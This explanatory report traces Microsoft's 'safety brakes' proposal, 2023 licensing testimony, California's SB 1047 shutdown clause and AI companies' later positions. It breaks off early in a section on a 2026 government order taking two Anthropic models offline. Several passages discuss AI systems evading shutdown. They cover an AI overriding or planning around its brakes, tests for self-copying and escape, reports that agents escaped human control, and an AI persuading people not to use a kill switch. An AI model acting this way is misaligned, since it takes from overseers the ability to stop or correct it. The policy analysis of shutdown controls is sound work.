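# Microsoft's "safety brakes" proposal and what AI companies say about the power to shut AI down

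## What are Microsoft's "safety brakes", and who would apply them?

In May 2023, Microsoft proposed that the law require "safety brakes", built-in ways to disengage or deactivate AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity, water, emergency services and communications. The proposal came about ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when ChatGPT had turned AI regulation from a specialist topic into a widely discussed one, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft chief says deep fakes are biggest AI concern* (The Star, 2023).

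Microsoft had a large stake in the answer. It had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year and built ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, as Fortune (2023) reported. It had also built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI, which used it to develop GPT-4, according to *Governing AI* (2023), the Microsoft policy paper that contains the brake proposal.

Microsoft's brake would give shutdown authority, the recognised power to make an AI system stop, to the system's operator and the datacentre where it runs. The operator can disengage the system, and the datacentre can cut it off. Two other kinds of actor can also stop a system. The developer of the model inside it can withdraw that model, which also stops every other product that depends on it. A government can order any of these three to act, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced two Anthropic models offline. An order that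 forces a model offline is a withdrawal order. Several actors can therefore hold shutdown authority at once.

### The 2023 proposal

The paper's main comparison is with the elevator. The public was slow to trust a metal box on a cable until 1854, when Elisha Otis, the elevator's inventor, hung his machine above a crowd at the World's Fair in New York, cut the cable and let the brake catch the car. Microsoft concluded from this example, and from household circuit breakers and the emergency brakes on school buses, that people accept a dangerous machine once it has a reliable way to stop.

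The comparisons blur the difference between automatic and manual brakes. Otis's brake and a circuit breaker trip by themselves, while a bus brake needs a trained driver. Microsoft wanted both. An AI system in charge of infrastructure should be able to detect unintended consequences and "disengage or deactivate", and "the right people" should be ready to use the brake quickly. The balance between automatic and human control would vary from system to system.

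Governments would decide which systems need a brake. The United States already has a list to start from, since its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, energy, communications and emergency services among them. But a whole sector is too wide a net. Electricity companies also use AI to draft emails and answer customers, and Microsoft saw no need for the same precautions on productivity tools or customer service agents. As a starting point for discussion it suggested covering systems that

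- take decisions or actions that affect large networked systems,
- handle or direct physical inputs and outputs,
- run autonomously or partly so, and
- carry a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

The list joins its four tests with "and", which could mean that a system has to meet all of them. Software that shifts money between banks may then be exempt, because it moves nothing physical, even if it could do great economic harm. Microsoft did not say whether it meant the list that strictly.

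Once a system falls within the class, its developer has to design the brake in from the start. The developer here is most naturally the firm that builds the grid controller or traffic manager, which may not be the firm that trained the model inside it. Microsoft was not quite consistent about who must build the brake. The foreword, by the company's president, Brad Smith, gives that duty to a system's operators, while the chapter gives it to developers. In a statute, that difference could determine whom a regulator pursues after a failure.

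The operator then tests the system and continues to monitor it, and the government makes sure that this happens. Microsoft wanted the finished product tested in its planned setting, reasoning that a model's safety depends on what people connect it to. It also set a high standard, saying it "should be provable" that the system lets humans stay in control at all times. Aviation and nuclear power, two of the fields Microsoft cited, have long experience with such demonstrations. Proving this for a large language model would be harder. Microsoft conceded a few pages later that it had sometimes learned the outer limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to users.

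Finally, the system may run only in a licensed AI datacentre, which has official approval to host it and can stop it if the application's own brake fails. Microsoft described this as a separate layer of protection. The datacentre need not belong to a large cloud company; a power company could build its own and apply for the licence, so it would not have to use Microsoft or its rivals. But a power company that owned its datacentre would control both brakes, so the two layers would be technically separate but run by the same organisation.

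### An electricity grid as an example

Suppose a power company uses an AI system to balance its grid. The system signals power stations and batteries to raise or lower their output so that generation matches demand from moment to moment. It meets all four of Microsoft's tests. A software firm built it around a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), which runs in a licensed datacentre some distance away. One evening demand climbs, but the system starts signalling power stations to cut output.

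The application's own brake should act first. Software checks between the AI and the grid catch commands that would unbalance supply and demand, disengage the AI, and return control to the engineers in the control room and their conventional software. An engineer who spots the trouble sooner can do the same by hand. The handover is as important as the stop, because the grid still needs balancing in the next second, and halting the AI with nothing to take its place could cause the blackout the brake was meant to prevent. Microsoft addressed this only in general terms, by making the brake part of a "comprehensive approach to system safety".

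If that brake fails, because the checks miss the bad commands or the instruction to disengage has no effect, the datacentre operator can still stop the commands by halting the computation or blocking the connection. But the datacentre's staff cannot easily notice the fault, because they can see the processors working but not the grid. Somebody at the power company has to call them. Microsoft expected "close and regular coordination" between the system's operator, the datacentre and the regulators, and stopping the commands in a case like this would depend heavily on it.

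By the evening of the emergency, officials have already put grid balancing in the covered class, required the brake, seen to the testing and licensed the datacentre. Companies apply the brake. Microsoft's chapter gives officials no switch of their own and no procedure for ordering a company to use its switch. A regulator might later revoke the datacentre's licence as a penalty, but that would be far too slow to save a grid. The model's developer has no role in the emergency either, unless it runs the datacentre. It could end the fault by withdrawing the model, but that would also stop every other customer's product.

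In public, Smith tended to speak of human control in general. In an interview that Fortune reported in August 2023, he said that AI in critical infrastructure requires that "we can slow things down or turn things off". The chapter is more specific, giving this power to employees of the company that operates the system and employees of the datacentre.

### Could an AI system work around its brake?

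Microsoft itself raised the objection that an AI system more capable than people might override its brakes, or predict each human response and plan around it. Adding layers of brakes may not help, since a system that can foresee the control room's reaction may also foresee the datacentre's.

The reply was based on tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The center had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. It concluded that neither model was capable enough to do this. Microsoft limited this conclusion to the models of the day. It called for continued research, an industry-wide commitment to such testing, and the licensing of frontier models to prepare for later developments.

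This answer is honest but limited. The tests gave reason to think that the models of spring 2023 could not overcome a safety brake, but the question was about stronger models.

Smith was just as confident about the near term in interviews. In June 2023 he was in Brussels, while Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) matched the company's proposals to the European Union's draft AI Act. He told Pitchers (2023) that safety brakes should exist "at multiple layers" and that AI did not threaten humanity. In a Canadian Press interview carried by Global News, he said he saw no existential threat over the next decade and wanted to "solve this problem before the problem arrives". His 2023 answer now has much weaker support, because OpenAI and Anthropic models have since been involved in security incidents during testing, as AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft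 President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such incidents are not the same as resisting shutdown, but they leave little reason to assume that a model will stay within its limits.

### The October 2026 version

In Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), Smith asked whether the most powerful technology in the world should not face at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. He repeated the comparison in a BBC podcast interview released on 11 October 2026, this time adding washing machines. He also spoke with new urgency. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Потрібні суворіші правила* (2026), he said that agents had escaped human control, that models had become a danger to cybersecurity worldwide, and that the time for regulation had come.

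*Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures that Smith asked for. The first was a "safety brake or emergency brake". The second was a legal duty to write incident reports, so that victims are told when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into their computer systems, as they already are after a data breach. The third, which Smith considered the most important, was for government testers to evaluate frontier models before release. He wanted Britain to lead, partly because he thinks its AI Security Institute is the best in the world at testing models and partly because the US government does not view Britain the way it views the EU. He considered voluntary pledges, including the accord that several AI companies had signed at the White House in September, a good step but no longer enough.

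Two days after the podcast came out, Smith told reporters in Dublin that industry and governments must "act with urgency" on safety standards, AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle. He then spoke at the International AI Summit there, and The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026) reports that he again argued that the industry needs regulation to keep people safe.

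Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had published his own version on X on 10 October. He addressed companies that use AI and, in the passages that the press reported, made no appeal to legislators. He said companies should contain an advanced model from the start and treat it as they would a powerful employee, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted someone with the proper authority to have the power to suspend a model or switch it off at any moment, even halfway through a job. The brake is one of seven principles. Several of the others concern evidence: tamper-proof records of what a model did, audits that do not depend on the model under review, and quick disclosure when something fails. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced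 AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports in its subheading that Nadella also warned companies against simply relying on model makers' assurances.

Both versions keep the core of the 2023 idea, which is that a person can stop the machine and that the means of stopping it is in place before anyone needs it. Both also widen its scope. Smith's brake now covers AI systems that control autonomous devices as well as critical infrastructure, so a warehouse robot could need one even if no public service depends on it. Nadella's covers any advanced model that a company deploys, whatever the model is used for.

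It has become less clear who would control the brake. In the 2023 proposal, the brake closest to the problem was in the application, and the operator used it. According to Constantin, Smith now wants it placed with the companies running the models and in the cloud infrastructure beneath them. The summary of *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) describes "an emergency brake for developers". In the grid example, this could move control of the brake from the power company to its supplier.

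Nadella, by contrast, wanted to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", as quoted in Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026). This leaves the authority with the company that deploys the model. The two positions can coexist if each party has a brake, and the result would look much like the layers in the 2023 plan with the model company added. As a cloud operator, Microsoft would hold a brake under both the 2023 plan and Smith's new one.

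Nadella's post also answers the work-around objection better than Microsoft did in 2023, because its argument doesn't depend on tests showing that models are too weak to evade control. He asked companies to assume the worst and keep the controls outside the model, so that the AI cannot alter or bypass its own safeguards, as the Korean reporter 정 (2026) explained in *MS CEO "AI 언제든 멈출 수 있어야"⋯비상 장치 강조*. A sufficiently capable system might still find a fault in the outer controls or talk an authorised person out of using them. Nadella expected stronger models to require finer shut-off technology and common standards.

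Smith still wants a brake in the cloud, but his three measures omit the datacentre licence, which would have required datacentres to have a brake under the 2023 proposal, and the tests for deciding which systems the law should cover. Microsoft has not filled in the detail in a successor to its 2023 paper either; the October 2026 entries in *Responsible AI*, the company's running list of posts on the subject, deal with education and AI literacy. Government evaluation before release would partly replace the licence, since officials could keep a model off the market by withholding approval, but companies would still control the brake once the model was running.

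## What licensing powers did OpenAI and Microsoft ask Congress to create in 2023?

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress for a licensing regime, under which a company would need a regulator's permission to train or release a frontier model. Under Microsoft's safety brakes proposal, companies would keep the power to stop an AI system. Licensing would move some of that power to government if the regulator could revoke licences as well as grant them. Only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked outright for the power to revoke licences, and he did so orally, after a senator had suggested it. Microsoft left that power out of its licensing chapter.

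### What Altman wrote and what he said

Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain threshold of capabilities. The aim was to make companies test their models before release, with outside help, and publish the results. The wording left open whether officials could refuse permission to build a powerful model or would only learn who was building one. In the statement, Altman did not propose a new agency or a power to revoke licences.

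According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. He proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences, which would give companies a reason to behave because they could "actually be taken out of business". Altman replied that this should clearly be part of what an agency can do.

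Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that licenses work above a certain scale of capabilities and "can take that license away". He also proposed tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape to outside computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Senators who supported an agency included Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

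Altman did not specify what a revocable licence would cover. Graham was talking about putting a company out of business, but Altman spoke of licensing an "effort", which could mean a company, a training project or a single model. Revoking a company's licence could close all its frontier products at once, while a company that lost the licence for one model could switch its customers to an older one the same day. Altman also did not tell the senators what kind of breach would justify revocation, or whether a company could keep its model running while it appealed.

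Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who testified beside him, was clearer about products already on the market. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and then a monitoring agency with authority "to call things back". He cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus said he would have withdrawn it temporarily, and that Microsoft's decision not to was one reason he had turned to policy work.

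### Which models would need a licence?

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easier approach was to require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. That amount would have to change over time, and it might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to require a licence for any model that could do certain dangerous things, which he thought was more accurate but harder. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named manipulating a person's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

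Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023. That fits awkwardly with his manipulation test. He had already told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. Depending on how strictly a regulator set the test, GPT-4 might have needed a licence immediately.

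A capability test also comes late, because a regulator can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts but can't fully test what a model can do until the model exists. Microsoft acknowledged that larger models had developed abilities nobody predicted, which smaller versions had not shown. It proposed starting with a computing threshold, despite the flaws that Altman had also described, and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order".

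### Microsoft's licensing plan

Microsoft published its paper nine days after the hearing. It endorsed Altman's call and supported a new regulator to run the system. Under Microsoft's plan, a developer would

- notify the regulator before a large training run,
- assess the risks, looking in particular for dangerous or unexpected capabilities,
- have its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release, and
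- monitor the model afterwards to check that its safeguards work and that people remain in control.

The process would include several checkpoints. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on the remaining risk and how well users and regulators could manage that risk.

To enforce all this, Microsoft wanted to license datacentres too. Few sites have the specialised computing that frontier models need; the Iowa supercomputer had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. A datacentre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. The operator could then help the regulator confirm that a developer had the right licences, and might report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run. Microsoft borrowed the idea from banking, where banks must verify their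 customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The regulator would not have to find every developer itself, because anyone training a frontier model would have to use a licensed datacentre.

The licensing chapter gives no grounds or procedure for revoking a licence. Microsoft wanted models monitored after release, but did not explain what should happen if the monitoring found one slipping out of human control. Its design suggests that if only licensed models may run in licensed datacentres, a datacentre would have to stop hosting any model that lost its licence, even if the developer objected. Microsoft did not draw that conclusion, and a statute would need to spell it out.

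### What could revocation actually stop?

Revoking a licence works best when the model runs only on computers its provider controls. Altman wrote that OpenAI kept the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its strongest models within the company and its partner Microsoft. Everyone else used those models over the internet. If a regulator had revoked a licence for GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to switch the model off in ChatGPT and in the service it sold to other developers, and Microsoft would have had to switch it off on its cloud.

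Microsoft called it "trivial" to move a model's weights across borders, and an American regulator cannot switch off a copy in another country. Published weights are even harder to control. OpenAI published the weights of an early model, GPT-2, in 2019, and neither OpenAI nor a government could later recall the copies that people had downloaded.

Licensed datacentres would only partly close this gap. They could refuse to run an unlicensed model, but Microsoft noted that running a model does not take the same highly specialised equipment as building one. Someone with a stolen copy would have many more places to run it than its developer had to train it. The licence protects against misuse of a stolen model mainly before release, by requiring the developer to test the model and guard the weights.

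Both companies also wanted international rules. Altman told the senators that the United States could use its power over the supply of AI chips to get other countries to accept common standards. Such standards would help control new models trained abroad, but would be less effective at controlling copies of old ones.

### Smith and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

By September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and Republican senator Josh Hawley, had drafted a framework for an AI law. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony of 12 September, Smith (2023) called it a "strong and positive step". He said it would create a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, which would carry out audits and follow technical developments. Developers would have to test models before deployment. The framework also included safety brakes,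 and Smith divided responsibility for them more clearly than Microsoft had in May. Developers would build the brakes, and the organisations deploying the systems would have to prove that they could use them.

Microsoft had joined the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety in July, but Smith told the senators that the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation. He again asked them to require licenses for cloud providers as well as frontier developers. Most AI models, such as those that only translate text, would need no new law.

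Smith did not mention revocation in the written testimony. He wanted countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations, much as common aviation standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. This would spare developers repeated approvals. Smith did not say whether other countries would have to act when one of them withdrew its approval.

Congress did not create the licensing regime. As of June 2025, it had passed no law giving regulators broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then, Altman and Smith had both urged senators to take a hands-off approach, Tech Policy Press reported.

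### Would licensing protect the companies that asked for it?

Several people at the May hearing worried that licensing would favor large companies. Marcus warned that an agency might achieve little except to "keep out the little players", because only big companies could afford to comply. Blumenthal made a similar point about rules that help "the big guys to get bigger", and Booker was alarmed at how few companies already controlled the technology.

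Altman answered that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for smaller companies and researchers. Because of the cost, he expected few companies to train frontier models, and he saw some benefit in having fewer to watch. He said others could build products on OpenAI's models.

These replies cover only small companies that stay small. A start-up that caught up with the leaders would face the full licensing burden just as it became a serious competitor, and a company that built on OpenAI's models would depend on OpenAI's licence as well as its prices. Microsoft also had an interest, since it could sell space in licensed datacentres, though it argued that developers would have several suppliers and could build their own sites. The cost of a licence would largely determine how far the regime protected incumbents, and neither company gave senators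 a figure.

Hawley worried that the industry would end up controlling the agency, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue its makers. Altman thought they already could, and Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, doubted that an agency would work without its own scientists, since the companies' experts would "run circles around them". An agency that depends on a company to explain its model will struggle to justify revoking the model's license, especially if the company challenges the decision in court.

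### Open models

Developers of open models publish their weights for anyone to download and adapt. Altman said he did not want to stop this work, and his threshold would exempt less capable models. He conceded, however, that a smaller model can still do great harm.

Microsoft wanted developers to monitor any frontier model above the threshold after release and to run it only in licensed datacentres. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do either, because it doesn't know where the copies are. Taken literally, these conditions would have banned open frontier models. In September, Smith listed the effect on open-source models among the matters that Congress needed to consider deeply, but he proposed no exemption or alternative.

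### IBM's case for regulating uses

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency at the same hearing. She wanted Congress to regulate what people do with AI instead of the technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects and test it for bias. Existing regulators could start on this immediately, while a new agency might delay action on harms already happening.

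Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it would be hard to separate the two under a law based on uses. Senator Chris Coons said that existing regulators lacked the money and legal powers for the job. Montgomery agreed, and she also conceded to Graham that some AI tools might need a licence.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, said Altman's proposals did not go far enough and should restrict the use of AI in policing and the use of biometric data.

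The choice affects what a regulator can shut down. Under IBM's approach, it could stop a bank from using a model to decide on loans while everyone else kept using it. That suits harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination, but it suits Altman's biological example much less well, because a model that can help someone create a dangerous pathogen is a risk wherever that person can access it. Microsoft wanted both kinds of rule, with existing law covering applications such as bank lending and licences covering the small group of frontier models those applications are built on.

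## Did the companies retreat from these positions by 2025?

OpenAI retreated the furthest. In 2023 Altman asked for a licensing agency, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Microsoft's testimony moved from licences to electricity and exports. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it came to support two state safety bills but later dropped a promise to pause unilaterally. Google and Meta had less to retreat from because they had not joined the call for licences.

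The California bill SB 1047 is the best test of what the companies would accept, because in 2024 it came close to making a shutdown capability a legal requirement.

### California's "full shutdown" clause

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill for models larger than any then known. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version, as far as the developer controlled them.

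The bill did not say when a developer had to use this capability. Each developer would have set its own conditions for a shutdown in a written safety protocol and published a redacted copy. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as in the grid example.

Companies that run large computing clusters would have needed a brake too. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. The bill resembled Microsoft's 2023 plan in requiring brakes at both the developer and the datacentre. But it selected models by their size and cost, whether or not they controlled any infrastructure. It also created no licensing regime, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee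 on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The bill would have given California's attorney general some power to stop a model through the courts. Under the June 2024 version that the committee analysed, the attorney general could seek a court order to fully shut down or delete a model, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text no longer mentions a shutdown order, but it lets the attorney general seek an injunction without that condition. Because the bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, a judge could probably still have ordered a company to take such a model offline.

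Critics feared that the clause would make open models impossible, since developers cannot recall downloaded copies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that "this kill switch will devastate the open-source community". *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Wiener had never meant the clause to cover such copies and amended the bill to make that clear. The amendment answered the objection, but it also meant that nobody would have been required to be able to stop a dangerous open model once people had downloaded it.

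### What the five companies said about the bill

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise questions of national security, such as biological and nuclear weapons, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken the United States against China. OpenAI did not object to the shutdown clause in the letter. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to state bodies.

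OpenAI said it wanted federal regulation instead. But the congressional bills it named would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. OpenAI did not repeat Altman's request for a licensing agency.

In a much more detailed response to the bill, Anthropic (2024) said in July that it would support it only with substantial amendments. It mainly objected that the state could sue a company for large penalties over inadequate precautions before any harm had happened. Anthropic thought the science was too new for officials to know which precautions worked, and said that using its own safety policy for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. It preferred to let companies write their own plans and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It did accept earlier enforcement against "imminent, catastrophic risks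 to public safety".

Anthropic's many proposed amendments left the developer's shutdown duty unchanged. But it asked legislators to delete the whole section on computing clusters, arguing that the section's rules for identifying customers duplicated federal ones. That section also contained the datacentre's brake, which Anthropic did not discuss. Anthropic also wanted to replace the legal remedy of deleting a model with "full securing", under which the company would keep a few heavily guarded copies. A court could then stop a model that had been very expensive to build without destroying it.

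Legislators adopted many of these changes. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Among other things, it worried that the attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". Anthropic was thus comfortable operating a brake itself but uneasy about letting the state apply one through a court.

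A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on the bill but preferred a national law. Microsoft had also written to legislators at length, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). This was a tepid response to a bill that would have put brakes in two of the places Microsoft cared about, although Microsoft had always directed its own plan at national governments.

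Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, was more worried about open models. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to safety standards that did not yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also warned of "regulatory fragmentation", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

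Liability was a large part of Meta's concern. Meta and others feared being held responsible for what other people did with their open models (Bensinger, 2024, *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*). OpenAI, Google and Meta all argued that the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI instead of developers, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Neither Google nor Meta attacks the shutdown clause itself in any of these reports.

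Their trade groups did attack it. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, listing "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among its faults. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed the letter. The groups gave little reason for opposing the switch. They combined the shutdown duty with the rules on identifying cloud customers, and argued that together these threatened privacy and security and would drive customers to foreign providers. That is a reasonable worry about collecting customers' data, but it hardly explains why they opposed requiring developers to be able to turn off their own models.

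A trade group's letter is also poor evidence of what any one member thinks. Anthropic had told the governor two weeks earlier that the bill was probably worth having. Still, membership let companies benefit from opposition to the clause without defending that opposition under their own names.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The veto ended the bill's requirement that companies be able to turn off models they directly control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. The Chamber had objected similarly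 to the size threshold.

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, after a group of experts convened by Newsom recommended a framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require a shutdown capability.

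### The promise to stop voluntarily

In May 2024, three months before the letters on SB 1047, the same five companies and 11 others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable and publish a framework for staying below it. If a company's safeguards could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

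In one respect the pledge went further than California's clause, which required only a shutdown capability and a statement of when the developer would use it. The pledge was voluntary, however, and a company could revise its own thresholds. Most signatories later published frameworks, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Companies that resisted the California bill could answer the charge of retreat by pointing to their Seoul promises as proof that they took the danger seriously. The bill's safety protocols were close to those they had promised to write, but they resisted enforcement by a state. Wiener argued that a law was needed because nobody knows who will run these companies in five years, or what "profit pressures" they will face, The Markup reported.

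### What Altman and Smith told the Senate in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how the United States could win the AI race. Altman asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". He said that requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would be "disastrous".

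This is hard to reconcile with the licences and pre-release tests he proposed in 2023, which amount to government approval. The exemptions he wanted then would not have covered OpenAI.

Smith testified beside him. In his written testimony, Smith focused on what American companies needed to compete: more electricity, more skilled workers and export rules that would let them sell AI abroad. He argued that the race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He did not renounce safety brakes, but he now urged senators to help companies build and supply more datacentres, where he had earlier urged them to license datacentres.

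In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for a national AI plan by proposing a voluntary partnership. Companies would share information with the federal government, and in return federal law would override state rules on the security of frontier models. Seven months earlier, in its letter to Wiener on SB 1047, OpenAI had said that regulating these models was a federal job. Now it was asking the federal government to override state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones. The proposal is better evidence of a retreat than the letter, since a company can oppose a state bill and still want a strong national law.

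### Europe complicates the story

OpenAI had resisted some regulation even before Altman supported licensing at his first Senate appearance in May 2023. TIME reported that June that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the EU's draft AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a label that would have brought strict duties.

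The final Act nonetheless gave officials a power that Microsoft's licensing chapter had left out. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so in practice the power comes close to a withdrawal order. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments adopted that summer delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this power in place.

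OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, knowing that this power was coming. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, so Meta remained subject to the Commission's authority.

By signing, four of the five companies showed that they were willing to work under a regulator that could take a model off the market. Their signatures are not evidence that they wanted one, because the law would have bound them anyway, and the only sure way to avoid it was to give up European customers.

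### Why did the positions change?

The change of administration explains the timing of OpenAI's boldest requests. In August 2024, OpenAI was still praising President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and within two months OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal scheme to officials who wanted less regulation. But the election cannot explain the opposition to SB 1047, which came before it, or the lobbying in Brussels.

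The companies most often gave competition with China as their reason. It became more pressing in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Yet OpenAI used China to argue for "a clear federal framework" in 2024 and for relief from state rules in 2025. Since OpenAI used the same argument for both policies, competition with China does not explain much about why the company moved from one to the other. China was also an obvious competitor in 2023, when Altman thought America could license its own developers and still lead.

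Commercial interest fits the details better. Meta defended open models, which it publishes; Smith asked for export rules that would help Microsoft sell cloud services; and OpenAI wanted protection from state laws that would apply mainly to companies like itself. Lovely recalls that Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, said in 2023, "I think the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours." But licensing could also have served the leading companies by keeping rivals out, so self-interest is consistent with both positions. By 2025, though, a company that already had little regulation had less to gain from asking for a licence.

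There is also a good case that the original proposals were narrower than people remember. Altman wanted licences only for models approaching human-level ability, and Microsoft never asked for a power to revoke licences. This explains much of Microsoft's apparent retreat and some of OpenAI's, but it doesn't explain why Altman called requiring approval before release "disastrous" in May 2025. Models were by then closer to the threshold he had described, so by his own reasoning the case for approval should have become stronger.

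## What have the companies said since Washington forced a model offline in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline, using a power that AI companies had until then discussed mostly in the abstract. Anthropic obeyed but objected, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute. Microsoft's Brad Smith thought Washington was right to act but lacked the proper tool. When officials asked OpenAI to delay a model two weeks later, it agreed and said little about it.

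### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. The company had called Mythos's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop users from accessing them. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations could use it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Whether Fable 5 was safe to sell therefore depended mostly on whether its safeguards worked.

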